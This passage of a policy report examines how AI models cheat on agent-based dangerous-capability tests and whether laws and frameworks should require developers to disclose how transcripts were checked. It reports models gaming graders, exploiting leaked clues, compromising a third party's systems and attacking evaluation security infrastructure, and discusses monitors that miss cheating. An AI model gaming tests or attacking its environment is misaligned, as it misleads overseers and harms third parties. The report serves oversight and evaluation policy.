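A false claim about the check would be much easier to prosecute. If a developer says it reviewed every passing run for cheating but read only 20, it has misrepresented how it manages the risk. A developer that says nothing about its check can't make this kind of false claim.

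Whether an inflated score counts also depends on what the test measures. An inflated score for autonomous cyberattacks relates directly to the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition doesn't list automated AI research, so an inflated time horizon like METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would count only if the developer connected it to one of the listed dangers, such as a model evading control.

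The good-faith exemption depends partly on what the developer knew. A developer that found cheating and published the uncorrected score without comment would struggle to claim good faith. If it never checked, it could honestly believe the score, and the dispute would be about whether publishing it unchecked was reasonable. Publishing an unchecked score is harder to defend now that METR, CAISI and AISI have all published evidence of cheating, but the laws don't set a standard for how much checking is enough.

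The ban gives developers a much stronger reason to disclose cheating they already know about than to look for it. A developer that checks its transcripts and hides what it finds takes a greater legal risk than one that never checks, though the safest course is to check and disclose the result.

Enforcement would also depend on someone, most likely an employee, telling the Attorney General, because outsiders rarely see the transcripts. California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations. These staff would probably include many people who run dangerous capability tests. New York's final RAISE Act has no section protecting whistleblowers, although other employment laws may protect them.

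Even a successful case might not cost the company much. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit might be a bigger deterrent.

Knowingly publishing an inflated score could breach all three laws, but a penalty is unlikely unless the score hid a risk or the developer lied about its checks.

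### Promises in a developer's own framework

A developer can also create an enforceable duty for itself, because all three laws penalise large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework that people would review every successful cyber run for cheating, skipping the review would be a violation, even if the scores were correct.

The obvious weakness is that developers choose what to promise. A careful company might write a detailed procedure and expose itself to penalties, while another might write only that it uses "appropriate evaluation methods". A company can also remove a promise later, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so readers would at least learn that it had abandoned the check.

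Frameworks must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If NIST finalises AI 800-2, its draft guidance on evaluations, the guidance could become one of the standards a developer has to address. But the laws don't name it or require developers to adopt every relevant standard.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than that of California and Illinois, which require only a description of the developer's approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, including how it assesses whether a model has reached a threshold. If a developer uses agent tests for this assessment, a detailed description should arguably explain how it decides which passes count.

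### What New York removed and what its regulator could add

The final RAISE Act does not require developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required this where reasonably possible. Developers would have had to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

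New York's Governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text. Developers still have to keep unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions, but this rule doesn't cover test records they never published.

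The loss of the old duty matters because records detailed enough to repeat a test should have shown, for example, whether the model had internet access and what instructions it received. An investigator who suspected an inflated score could have started with those records. The duty would not itself have been a check for cheating, since anyone who repeats a test gets new runs instead of the original ones.

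The amendment also changed the rule on false statements. According to National Law Review, the earlier law prohibited knowing falsehoods and material "omissions" in the required documents. That could have covered a developer that found its model had passed tests by cheating and deliberately left this out of its report. The final ban mentions only statements, so the Attorney General would have to argue that the omission made the published score misleading. However, the Attorney General no longer has to prove that the developer knew the statement was false.

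Section 1429 of New York's law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. Of the three state laws, this one comes closest to letting a regulator require developers to explain how they checked their transcripts.

The office could, for example, require each transparency report to answer the five disclosure questions for every agent test that informed a threshold decision. It has a good argument that the law allows this, because the law's list of examples is explicitly open-ended and the same section authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the law. A developer might object that the power to "consider" a requirement does not include the power to impose one, and that the listed examples are about other things, such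 as information after a safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. A court might not accept the office's argument.

The office will also publish an annual report from January 2028, in which it can recommend changes to the law. If it doubts its power to require disclosure, it could ask the legislature to settle the question.

### What auditors must examine in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have relevant technical experience, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first such mandate in the country.

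The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible
- the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed
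- the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest

Nothing on this list requires the auditor to rerun tests or read transcripts. Latham & Watkins calls the audit a compliance audit, and an auditor could confirm that a transparency report contains summaries of the results and never check whether those results are right.

Two good arguments support going further. A developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework promises transcript reviews, the auditor should check that they happened. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, and an auditor can hardly judge whether a cyber score is misleading without asking how the model passed the tests.

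Auditors would have the access they need to count how many passes the developer had reviewed and rejected. The developer must give them all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include transcripts. It can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes, but neither restriction would prevent them from making this count.

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary of the audit's findings and an appropriately redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must explain how it checked the developer, but the developer doesn't have to explain how it checked its own test results.

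An annual audit may also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic, for example, announced a successor to Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. An auditor could find a problem with a score after most users had moved to a newer model. The finding could still improve the developer's procedure for later tests if the auditor treats transcript checks as an internal control and doesn't just look for mistakes in individual reports.

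Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". No other provision in the three laws mentions verifying what developers say about their models. But this one governs only the summary's format, not its content. Software could compare scores across hundreds of reports without detecting that some scores included copied answers. The Act encourages but doesn't require developers to follow industry best practices in these reports. It also gives the state's emergency management agency no general power like New York's to add publication requirements.

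Developers could comply with a future federal law instead of the Illinois rules if the agency designated that law as an acceptable alternative. To qualify, the federal law would need rules on audits and incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

### The three federal proposals

Congress is considering three proposals for a more powerful regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison mentions no rule on transcript review, so an agency would probably have to rely on the general provisions for evaluations.

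Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, and the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. If the provision establishing these evaluations lets the regulator decide how the organisations work, the regulator could require them to check successful runs for cheating and report how they checked. The lack of safety standards wouldn't prevent this, because a requirement to describe a test is not a safety standard.

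The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also included model cards and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If the revised version keeps the model cards, they would be the natural place to describe how transcripts were checked for cheating.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent verification organisations. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation.

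The approval requirement could give an agency strong leverage, because the agency could refuse to rely on a test result until the application explained how the transcripts were checked for cheating. A developer would take a delayed release much more seriously than a $1 million penalty.

But if a high score could block a release, requiring approval would give developers a reason to reclassify passes as cheating, including honest ones. The agency would need to see the original score, the corrected score and how often the check flagged honest runs. Otherwise, a developer could use the check to hide a real capability.

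The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Because the evaluators would do the testing themselves, they could read the transcripts without relying on the developer's description. The draft would also require models to meet government safety standards, which could specify how to check a test for cheating.

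The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If an older model had cheated more than its successor, unchecked scores would understate the growth, and a company that had exceeded the limit might appear to be within it. CAISI could therefore justify requiring integrity checks as part of enforcing the limit.

The public may not learn how transcripts were checked for cheating. CAISI already understands the problem, but it didn't explain in its three evaluations from 2026 how anyone checked the transcripts. Giving government evaluators better access wouldn't change that unless the law or the agency also required them to publish their methods.

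Most of the SAFE draft's measures wouldn't start until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of its rules wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028, after Illinois's audit requirement had begun.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The auditors could start checking transcripts a year before the Illinois requirement begins if their instructions cover how developers obtained their test scores.

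## What unchecked scores do to decisions based on thresholds

A company rarely decides that a model is dangerous because of one score, but it may decide that a model is not dangerous largely because its scores are low. Cheating can inflate a score and lead to restrictions the model doesn't need, while overcorrecting for cheating can hide a capability the model really has.

### How companies use scores

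Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every new frontier model takes a set of automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, called High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the level and recommend no further action. If the scores are above them, the group can conclude that it has or ask for more evidence, such as testing by human experts.

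OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its obligations in California and the EU, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In both documents, the final finding is a judgement on all the evidence, including the "methodological robustness" of the results. Checking for cheating is clearly part of assessing that robustness.

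Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests, to flag that a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of testing. A model can cross an alert threshold without the company concluding that it has reached that capability level.

Anthropic's policy now depends less on fixed thresholds. It once let Anthropic deploy a model with standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed the policy substantially, according to GovAI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle. In the September system card, Anthropic based its conclusions about biology and AI research mainly on what experts and staff had seen the model do.

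Scores come closest to settling a decision when a company concludes that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for Critical biological capability. Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI "therefore" concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. The closest result was 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600, on predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. Undetected cheating wouldn't weaken this conclusion, just as it wouldn't weaken METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol.

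### A model near a 50% threshold

Suppose a company sets an indicative threshold of 50% on a cyber test and runs its new model 200 times. The grader passes 110 runs. Reviewers read the transcripts and find that the model cheated in 16 of those passes.

| Treatment of the cheated runs | Calculation | Score | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 110 / 200 | 55% | Yes |
| Drop them | 94 / 184 | 51% | Yes |
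| Count them as failures | 94 / 200 | 47% | No |
| Count them as failures and allow for missed cases | 90 / 200 | 45% | No |

The last row assumes that the reviewers catch 80% of cheating. Since they found 16 cases, the total would be about 20, which would leave 90 honest passes.

The same model and transcripts could lead to different decisions depending on the score. Under a process like OpenAI's, a score of 55% would go to the company's safety panel as a crossed threshold, while at 47% the process could end without one.

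This would be a close call even without cheating. For a score near 50% on 200 independent runs, the 95% interval extends about seven percentage points either way. The company could shrink that to about two points with 2,000 runs. But if the model kept cheating at the same rate, the eight-point gap between the unchecked score and the 47% would remain.

### Restrictions a model doesn't need

If the model would score 47% or less without cheating, the unchecked result triggers safeguards that the company's own policy doesn't call for. The restrictions on Astra show how burdensome such safeguards can be, although nothing suggests that those restrictions were needless. After OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*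 (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

Restrictions also burden users. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

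For any single model, a needless restriction is usually a smaller mistake than a missed danger, because the company can lift the restriction once it discovers the error. Repeated false alarms would do more damage, since staff and regulators might start to discount high scores.

Inflated scores can also make a useful test appear saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI has stopped using CVE-Bench in its assessment of High cyber capability because the benchmark is saturated. Real progress probably explains most of this, but CVE-Bench is also where CAISI found the highest rate of successful cheating. A developer that hasn't checked its transcripts can't tell whether its models score high because they have improved or because they cheated.

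### Corrections that hide a capability

Counting all 16 cheated runs as failures may understate the model's capability. If the model could have solved ten of those tasks without cheating, its score would have been 52%, and the corrected score of 47% would wrongly put it below the threshold.

The shortcut itself may also be dangerous. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the vulnerability it was given. It then recalled a different known vulnerability and used that to run arbitrary code. OpenAI gives this as an example of why Astra's 100% score may be inflated. The pass is poor evidence that Astra can exploit a flaw it has never seen, but it shows that Astra can attack software with an old, unpatched flaw. A company that only marked the run as a failure would lose that information.

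The Hugging Face incident is a more serious example. According to OpenAI, agents running the ExploitGym evaluation compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. A benchmark should give no credit for such an attack, but a successful one may be better evidence of dangerous skill than an honest pass.

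OpenAI already tries to keep refusals from hiding a capability. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so whether Astra crossed the threshold depended on how OpenAI scored 16 answers. Excluding those 16 would have given 38 out of 44, or 86%.

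OpenAI treats cheating the opposite way in PostTrainBench Lite, one of its tests of AI research ability. The model gets five hours to improve a small language model, and a judge gives zero to any attempt it classifies as cheating, such as training on the test answers.

The difference is partly justified. Refusals come largely from safety training, which a determined attacker may be able to get around, so the knowledge behind a refusal is a concern. A model that cheats is trying to pass, and it may have cheated because it couldn't find an honest solution. Zero is therefore a more reasonable guess for a cheated run than for a refusal, but it is still the least cautious guess when a test is meant to rule out a danger.

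### The range between the two treatments

Counting cheated runs as failures gives a lower bound on what the model could have scored honestly, and counting them as successes gives an upper bound. If q is the share of the 16 cheated runs that the model would have passed honestly, then:

honest score = (94 + 16q) / 200

The result is 47% when q is 0 and 55% when q is 1. It reaches 50% when q is 0.375, or six of the 16 runs. So the threshold decision depends on whether the model could have done at least six of those tasks without cheating.

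Dropping the cheated runs gives the same score as setting q to 51%, the model's success rate on the other 184 runs, so it still assumes a value for q. If the model cheated mostly on hard tasks, as METR's experience with agents suggests, 51% is too high.

Missed cheating widens the range by reducing the lower bound to 45%. It doesn't change the upper bound, because the missed cases already count as passes. Failed cheating can raise the upper bound. Suppose ten of the model's 90 failed runs failed because it tried shortcuts that didn't work. If it could have passed all ten honestly, the upper bound would be 120 out of 200, or 60%.

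A range of 45% to 60% is good enough for many decisions. If the threshold were 40% or 65%, both ends of the range would lead to the same decision, and nobody would need to estimate q. The range doesn't settle the decision when the threshold falls inside it. Ranges can be much wider for measures that aren't simple pass rates. METR's time horizon for Sol, for example, ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270.

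The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the affected tasks again. In the example, 16 new runs would replace a guess about q with evidence, although so few would still leave some doubt. The evaluator would also need to read the new transcripts, in case the model had found another way to cheat. Repeating the runs in which the model tried to cheat but failed would also help settle the upper bound.

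OpenAI's experts did something similar after discovering a flaw in their own setup. They had asked Astra to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the security protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra hadn't cheated, but the second attempt removed much of the doubt about its first success.

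If a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator should use the end of the range that makes its claim harder to support. A company claiming its model is below 50% should have to show this with the upper bound, while one claiming its model has demonstrated a skill should use the lower bound.

A safety margin has a similar effect. If the company in the example had decided to act at 40%, every treatment in the table would have led to the same safeguards. The drawback would be more restrictions on models whose true scores are below 50%.

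### An inflated reference model

An inflated score does the most harm to safety when it later becomes the standard for judging a new model. The EU Code of Practice lets developers skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks.

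Suppose the reference model scored 60%, but 12 of those percentage points came from cheating, so its score without cheating was 48%. A new model that scores 58% without cheating passes the score test, even though it is ten points more capable than the reference model. Under the Code's other conditions, a developer that knew about a difference in capability likely to increase the risk couldn't treat the new model as similarly safe, but a developer that never checked the old transcripts wouldn't know about the difference.

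Checking only the new model for cheating can be worse than checking neither model. Suppose the new model scores 66%, including eight points from cheating, while the reference model's unchecked score is still 60%. Without any check, the new model fails the comparison and gets a full assessment. If the developer corrects only the new score, it falls to 58% and the model passes. Developers could easily make this mistake, since they may have a better monitor now than when they tested the old model. They can avoid it by running the same check on both sets of transcripts.

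A similar problem could arise between companies. OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, and it would also have to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. An inflated score for a competitor's model could still be used to argue for weaker safeguards, so rigorous confirmation should include checking how that model got its score.

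### Comparing models that cheat at different rates

Models cheat at very different rates, so unchecked scores may not rank them reliably. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs.

The right-hand column below illustrates the effect such differences could have, assuming that every model had an unchecked score of 55% and cheated in the same share of its passes as it did in Gray Swan's runs.

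| Model | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) | Illustration: 55% score after removing cheated passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 54.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 50.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 20.5% |

Five models with the same unchecked score could have very different abilities. Among the three that cheated least, the correction makes a four-point difference, which would matter only near a threshold. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would lose more than half their scores.

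Gray Swan's cheating rates aren't suitable for correcting a real score, because they come from different tasks, and a model that often cheats on one kind of test may have no opportunity to do so on another. A model can also cheat on a run and still fail it. A monitor may miss more cheating by some models than by others, so even the ranking of models by cheating rate could be wrong.

The developer's name doesn't reliably predict a model's rate either. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by a factor of almost eight. A company comparing its new model with its earlier ones therefore has the same problem as a regulator comparing models from different companies.

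### Decisions about real models

OpenAI said that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench might be inflated, but its cyber rating for Astra, a threshold decision, didn't depend on that score. Astra far outperformed Sol on OpenAI's internal set of vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. It also broke into the official release of the browser and a hardened operating system without guidance from the experts supervising it.

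Some of the evidence conflicted. Irregular, the outside evaluator, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so this result could support a lower rating, but OpenAI chose the higher one. The conflict was over which targets Astra could defeat, not whether it had cheated.

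METR also based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol on other evidence, because the time horizon was too uncertain to use. OpenAI placed Sol below the High level for AI self-improvement, which is one step below the Critical level that METR was considering.

In another case, reading transcripts led OpenAI to drop a test without changing a rating. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had worked it out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

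If the test gives credit only for an exactly right answer, a model that knows from that clue that there is one correct protein can score 20% by guessing, compared with about 3% for a model that has to guess among every possible combination. The leak alone could therefore have taken a model two-thirds of the way to the indicative threshold of 30%. Astra scored zero, so the leak didn't affect its rating.

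None of these decisions depended on whether a cheated run counted as a pass, but that is weak evidence that such decisions don't happen. If a company removes cheated passes before publication and reports only the final score, outsiders can't tell whether counting them would have put the score over the threshold. If the company never looks for cheating, the question of how to count cheated runs doesn't come up.

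Newer ratings may leave less room for this uncertainty. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in this category requires stronger security controls.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it used to assess that threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which scores bear most directly on the rating, and so where an undetected shortcut or an overcorrection would matter most.

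## Should disclosure be required, and what should it contain?

Anyone who publishes a dangerous capability score from an agent test should have to say whether they checked the runs for cheating, how they checked, and how the check affected the score. A publisher that didn't check could comply by saying so. OpenAI and CAISI have recommended parts of this, but only as voluntary practice. Unattributed arguments below are this report's own analysis.

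### The case for a requirement

One reason to require disclosure is that models sometimes pass agent tests by cheating, which METR and CAISI have both confirmed by reading transcripts. The evidence doesn't extend to multiple-choice tests, where a model without tools has little opportunity to cheat.

Cheating must also be able to change a score enough to matter. Accounting for it halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to 6. But the cheating that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified would have changed scores by less than their ordinary uncertainty, and none of the published threshold decisions on Sol, Astra or Mythos 5.1 visibly depended on a pass obtained by cheating. Because the effect is sometimes large and often negligible, readers need to know how large it is in each case.

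Readers can't tell from a score alone whether it depended on cheating. If METR had published a 13-hour time horizon for GPT-5.4, readers would have had no reason to suspect from that number that half of it depended on cheating. Results for individual tasks can hint at cheating, but a copied flag looks the same as one captured honestly.

The last premise is that disclosure takes little extra work once someone has done a check. This is true of most of the answers. A publisher can reuse the description of its monitor, and reviewers who reject passes know how many they rejected. The error rate is the exception. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring it well takes about 100 confirmed cases of cheating, so a rule should let publishers answer "not measured" for it.

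These premises show that disclosure is worthwhile, but requiring it is justified only if publishers don't disclose voluntarily, and many don't. CAISI advised evaluators to describe their transcript reviews, then answered none of the five disclosure questions in three evaluations the following year. Anthropic described a check for only one of four cyber benchmarks. Both organisations understand the problem, so more encouragement probably won't fix it. METR disclosed a good deal about Sol without being legally required to, but someone comparing several models needs answers from every publisher.

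Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Otherwise, she writes, it is hard to tell a good investigation from a poor one, and easier for companies to choose friendly evaluators. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same reasoning applies to test scores. A lenient reviewer who accepts every pass will produce a higher score than a strict one, and readers can only tell the two reviewers apart if both explain what they did.

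### Time and cost

CAISI warns that reading transcripts manually can be "prohibitively time-consuming", and evaluators often have to finish before a release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1. METR also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, which made reading its transcripts especially important.

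Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs, 400 of which pass, and each transcript takes 40 minutes to read. One person would need 267 hours to read the passing transcripts and could read about 120 of them in ten working days. A rule requiring people to read every transcript would delay releases or discourage outside testing.

A duty to describe the check avoids this problem, because an evaluator that ran out of time could report that it had read 120 of the 400 passes. It could also use a monitor to choose which passes to read, and one person could review 50 flagged passes in about 33 hours. At the price AISI paid for its automated search, scanning all 1,000 runs would cost about £330, although a careful check for cheating may cost more.

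Evaluators can also start with the runs that matter most, such as Mythos 5.1's 17 top-scoring runs on OSS-Fuzz. CAISI recommends storing human reviewers' labels so that evaluators can reuse them to test later versions of a monitor. Measuring an error rate should therefore take less work over time.

Some reviews will still run past the release date. The publisher could then mark the score as partly reviewed and complete the statement later. The mark should appear beside the score, because many readers won't return for an update.

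### Disagreement over what counts as cheating

Evaluators define cheating differently, and two people using the same definition can disagree about whether a transcript shows it. A law that imposed one definition would soon be out of date, since new models find new shortcuts. It might also force evaluators to reject legitimate solutions, as CAISI's original rules for CVE-Bench could have done.

A disclosure rule can avoid this by requiring publishers to give their definition without telling them which one to use, but then their counts won't be directly comparable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of evaluations in general that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

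A small set of common disclosures would help. Every publisher could report how many passes used a looked-up or leaked answer and how many satisfied the grader without doing the intended task, with disputed cases listed separately. If a model passed 40 of 100 runs, with three clear cases of cheating and two disputed ones, readers would see that the score was 37% or 35%, depending on whether the disputed cases counted as cheating. They could then judge whether the dispute mattered.

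### Confidential content and leaked solutions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is a strong argument against publishing transcripts of cyberattacks, but a weak one against publishing the number of passes that reviewers rejected.

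The redaction terms Anthropic agreed with METR support this distinction. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged communications and information about model architectures as examples of protected material. An account of how someone checked a cyber test wouldn't normally contain any of these.

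However, if an evaluator published the exact prompts and keywords its monitor used, later models might learn from them how to avoid detection. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't share its prompts, as Cotra notes. Publishers could do the same and still answer all five questions.

Publishing transcripts can also leak solutions, because a transcript may show a worked answer that a later model could find online or see in training. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solution files only on request, or make them harder for software to collect automatically. Evaluators can also publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. A disclosure statement creates little risk of leaking solutions, as long as it doesn't identify a shortcut that still works.

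When a publisher withholds something relevant, it should say so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says at the start that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A sentence like this lets readers tell a complete account from a censored one.

### Empty statements and weak checks

Once a statement becomes compulsory, lawyers may reduce it to a formula such as "we reviewed transcripts and identified no material issues", which a publisher could write however few transcripts it had read.

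A publisher that has to report how many runs it reviewed, how many passes it rejected, and the score before and after those rejections can't reuse the same sentence for every model. A false number would also be easier to challenge than a vague assurance under the state bans on misleading statements. Standard wording is fine if it makes a claim specific enough that it could be false, as METR's sentence about redactions does.

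A more serious objection is that disclosure can create false confidence. Suppose 40 of the 400 passes came from cheating, and the monitor catches 42% of cases, the lowest rate in the monitor tests described earlier. The publisher removes the 17 passes the monitor catches and reports that the score has fallen from 40% to 38.3%. Readers will probably assume that the remaining passes involved no cheating, although 23 did and the correct score is 36%.

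If the publisher also reports that the check catches 42% of cases, readers can work out that 17 detected cases imply about 40 in total. If it hasn't measured the error rate, the disclosure only partly answers the objection. "Error rate not measured" should make readers cautious, but some will ignore it and trust the score more than they would have without any statement. It would help to put the warning next to the corrected score, and to train regulators to treat "we found none" as weak evidence unless they know how much the check would miss.

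OpenAI's playbook describes the opposite risk, that standards without validity checks can lead people to overstate their confidence in a safety claim. Saying nothing about a check can also mislead readers, who may assume that such a well-known problem has been dealt with.

### A penalty for looking hardest

Two evaluators might test the same model and each have 40 cheated passes among 400. If one uses a good monitor and finds 36, while the other uses a poor one and finds ten, the careful evaluator reports more than three times as much cheating. It may then face headlines about a model that cheats. METR's openness about Sol produced headlines of this kind.

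Disclosure could make this worse by putting the counts in every report, but it would also explain the difference. If one evaluator reports that its monitor catches 90% of cases and the other reports 25%, both counts imply about 40 cheated passes. The counts should therefore never appear without the monitor's error rate or a statement that nobody measured it.

Evaluators that check for cheating and report it are at the greatest disadvantage when others can stay silent. At present, an evaluator that doesn't check has nothing embarrassing to report. A disclosure rule would require it to write "we did not check these runs". That may still sound better than "one pass in ten came from cheating", so regulators and customers would need to treat the unchecked score as less reliable.

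A legislature could also protect honest corrections. If a publisher finds cheating in an old evaluation and promptly corrects the score, the correction alone shouldn't count as proof that the original was misleading. Without this protection, the publisher's lawyers might advise against searching old transcripts at all.

### What published transcripts allow

Publishing the transcripts would make much of a disclosure statement unnecessary, because outsiders could check the runs themselves. They could also check for loopholes discovered after publication, which a disclosure statement could not have covered. For example, once users discovered the version-history loophole, they could search for it in the SWE-bench leaderboard's public logs of earlier runs.

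Outsiders can also look for problems other than cheating, as the Princeton researchers did with customer-service transcripts. And they can apply one definition of cheating to every model, as Luo and colleagues did on SWE-Bench Pro.

But outside auditors should answer the five questions too, because their monitors can also miss cheating. An audit that reported only how many cheating runs it found would leave readers with the same doubts as a system card does.

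Public logs also depend on volunteers to check them, and volunteers will concentrate on popular benchmarks. When publishers have to withhold transcripts, someone still has to check the runs privately or publish a description of the check.

### Four designs for a rule

The following designs differ mainly in who can verify the result.

| Design | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
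| A statement of whether and how the publisher checked the runs | Whether anyone looked, and by what method | Readers can't see the effect on the score |
| The statement, plus counts and corrected scores | How much the result depends on cheated passes | Readers have to trust the publisher's counts |
| Confidential transcripts for a regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes its findings | The regulator needs skilled staff |
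| Review by an independent body | The reviewer's findings, subject to redactions | It depends on the reviewer's access and independence |

The invented model near a 50% threshold passed 110 of its 200 runs and cheated in 16 of those passes. If the publisher had to state only its method, readers would see a score and learn that two people had read the passes. Without the counts, they wouldn't know that the score is 55% if the cheating passes count as successes and 47% if they count as failures. The second design, which also requires the counts, adds almost no work once the review is complete, and it gives readers the information that affects the decision.

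The weakness of requiring disclosure is that a publisher could understate the cheating. A regulator with access to the transcripts could discover this without repeating the whole review. If a publisher says it has removed every cheated pass, but one in ten of the remaining passes is cheated, a reviewer who reads 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. Reading them would take about 20 hours. This check would miss small discrepancies, but those are less likely to affect a decision.

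Confidential access to transcripts can't replace public disclosure. The EU's AI Office already receives sample transcripts, but readers of a system card don't learn from that how anyone checked the score.

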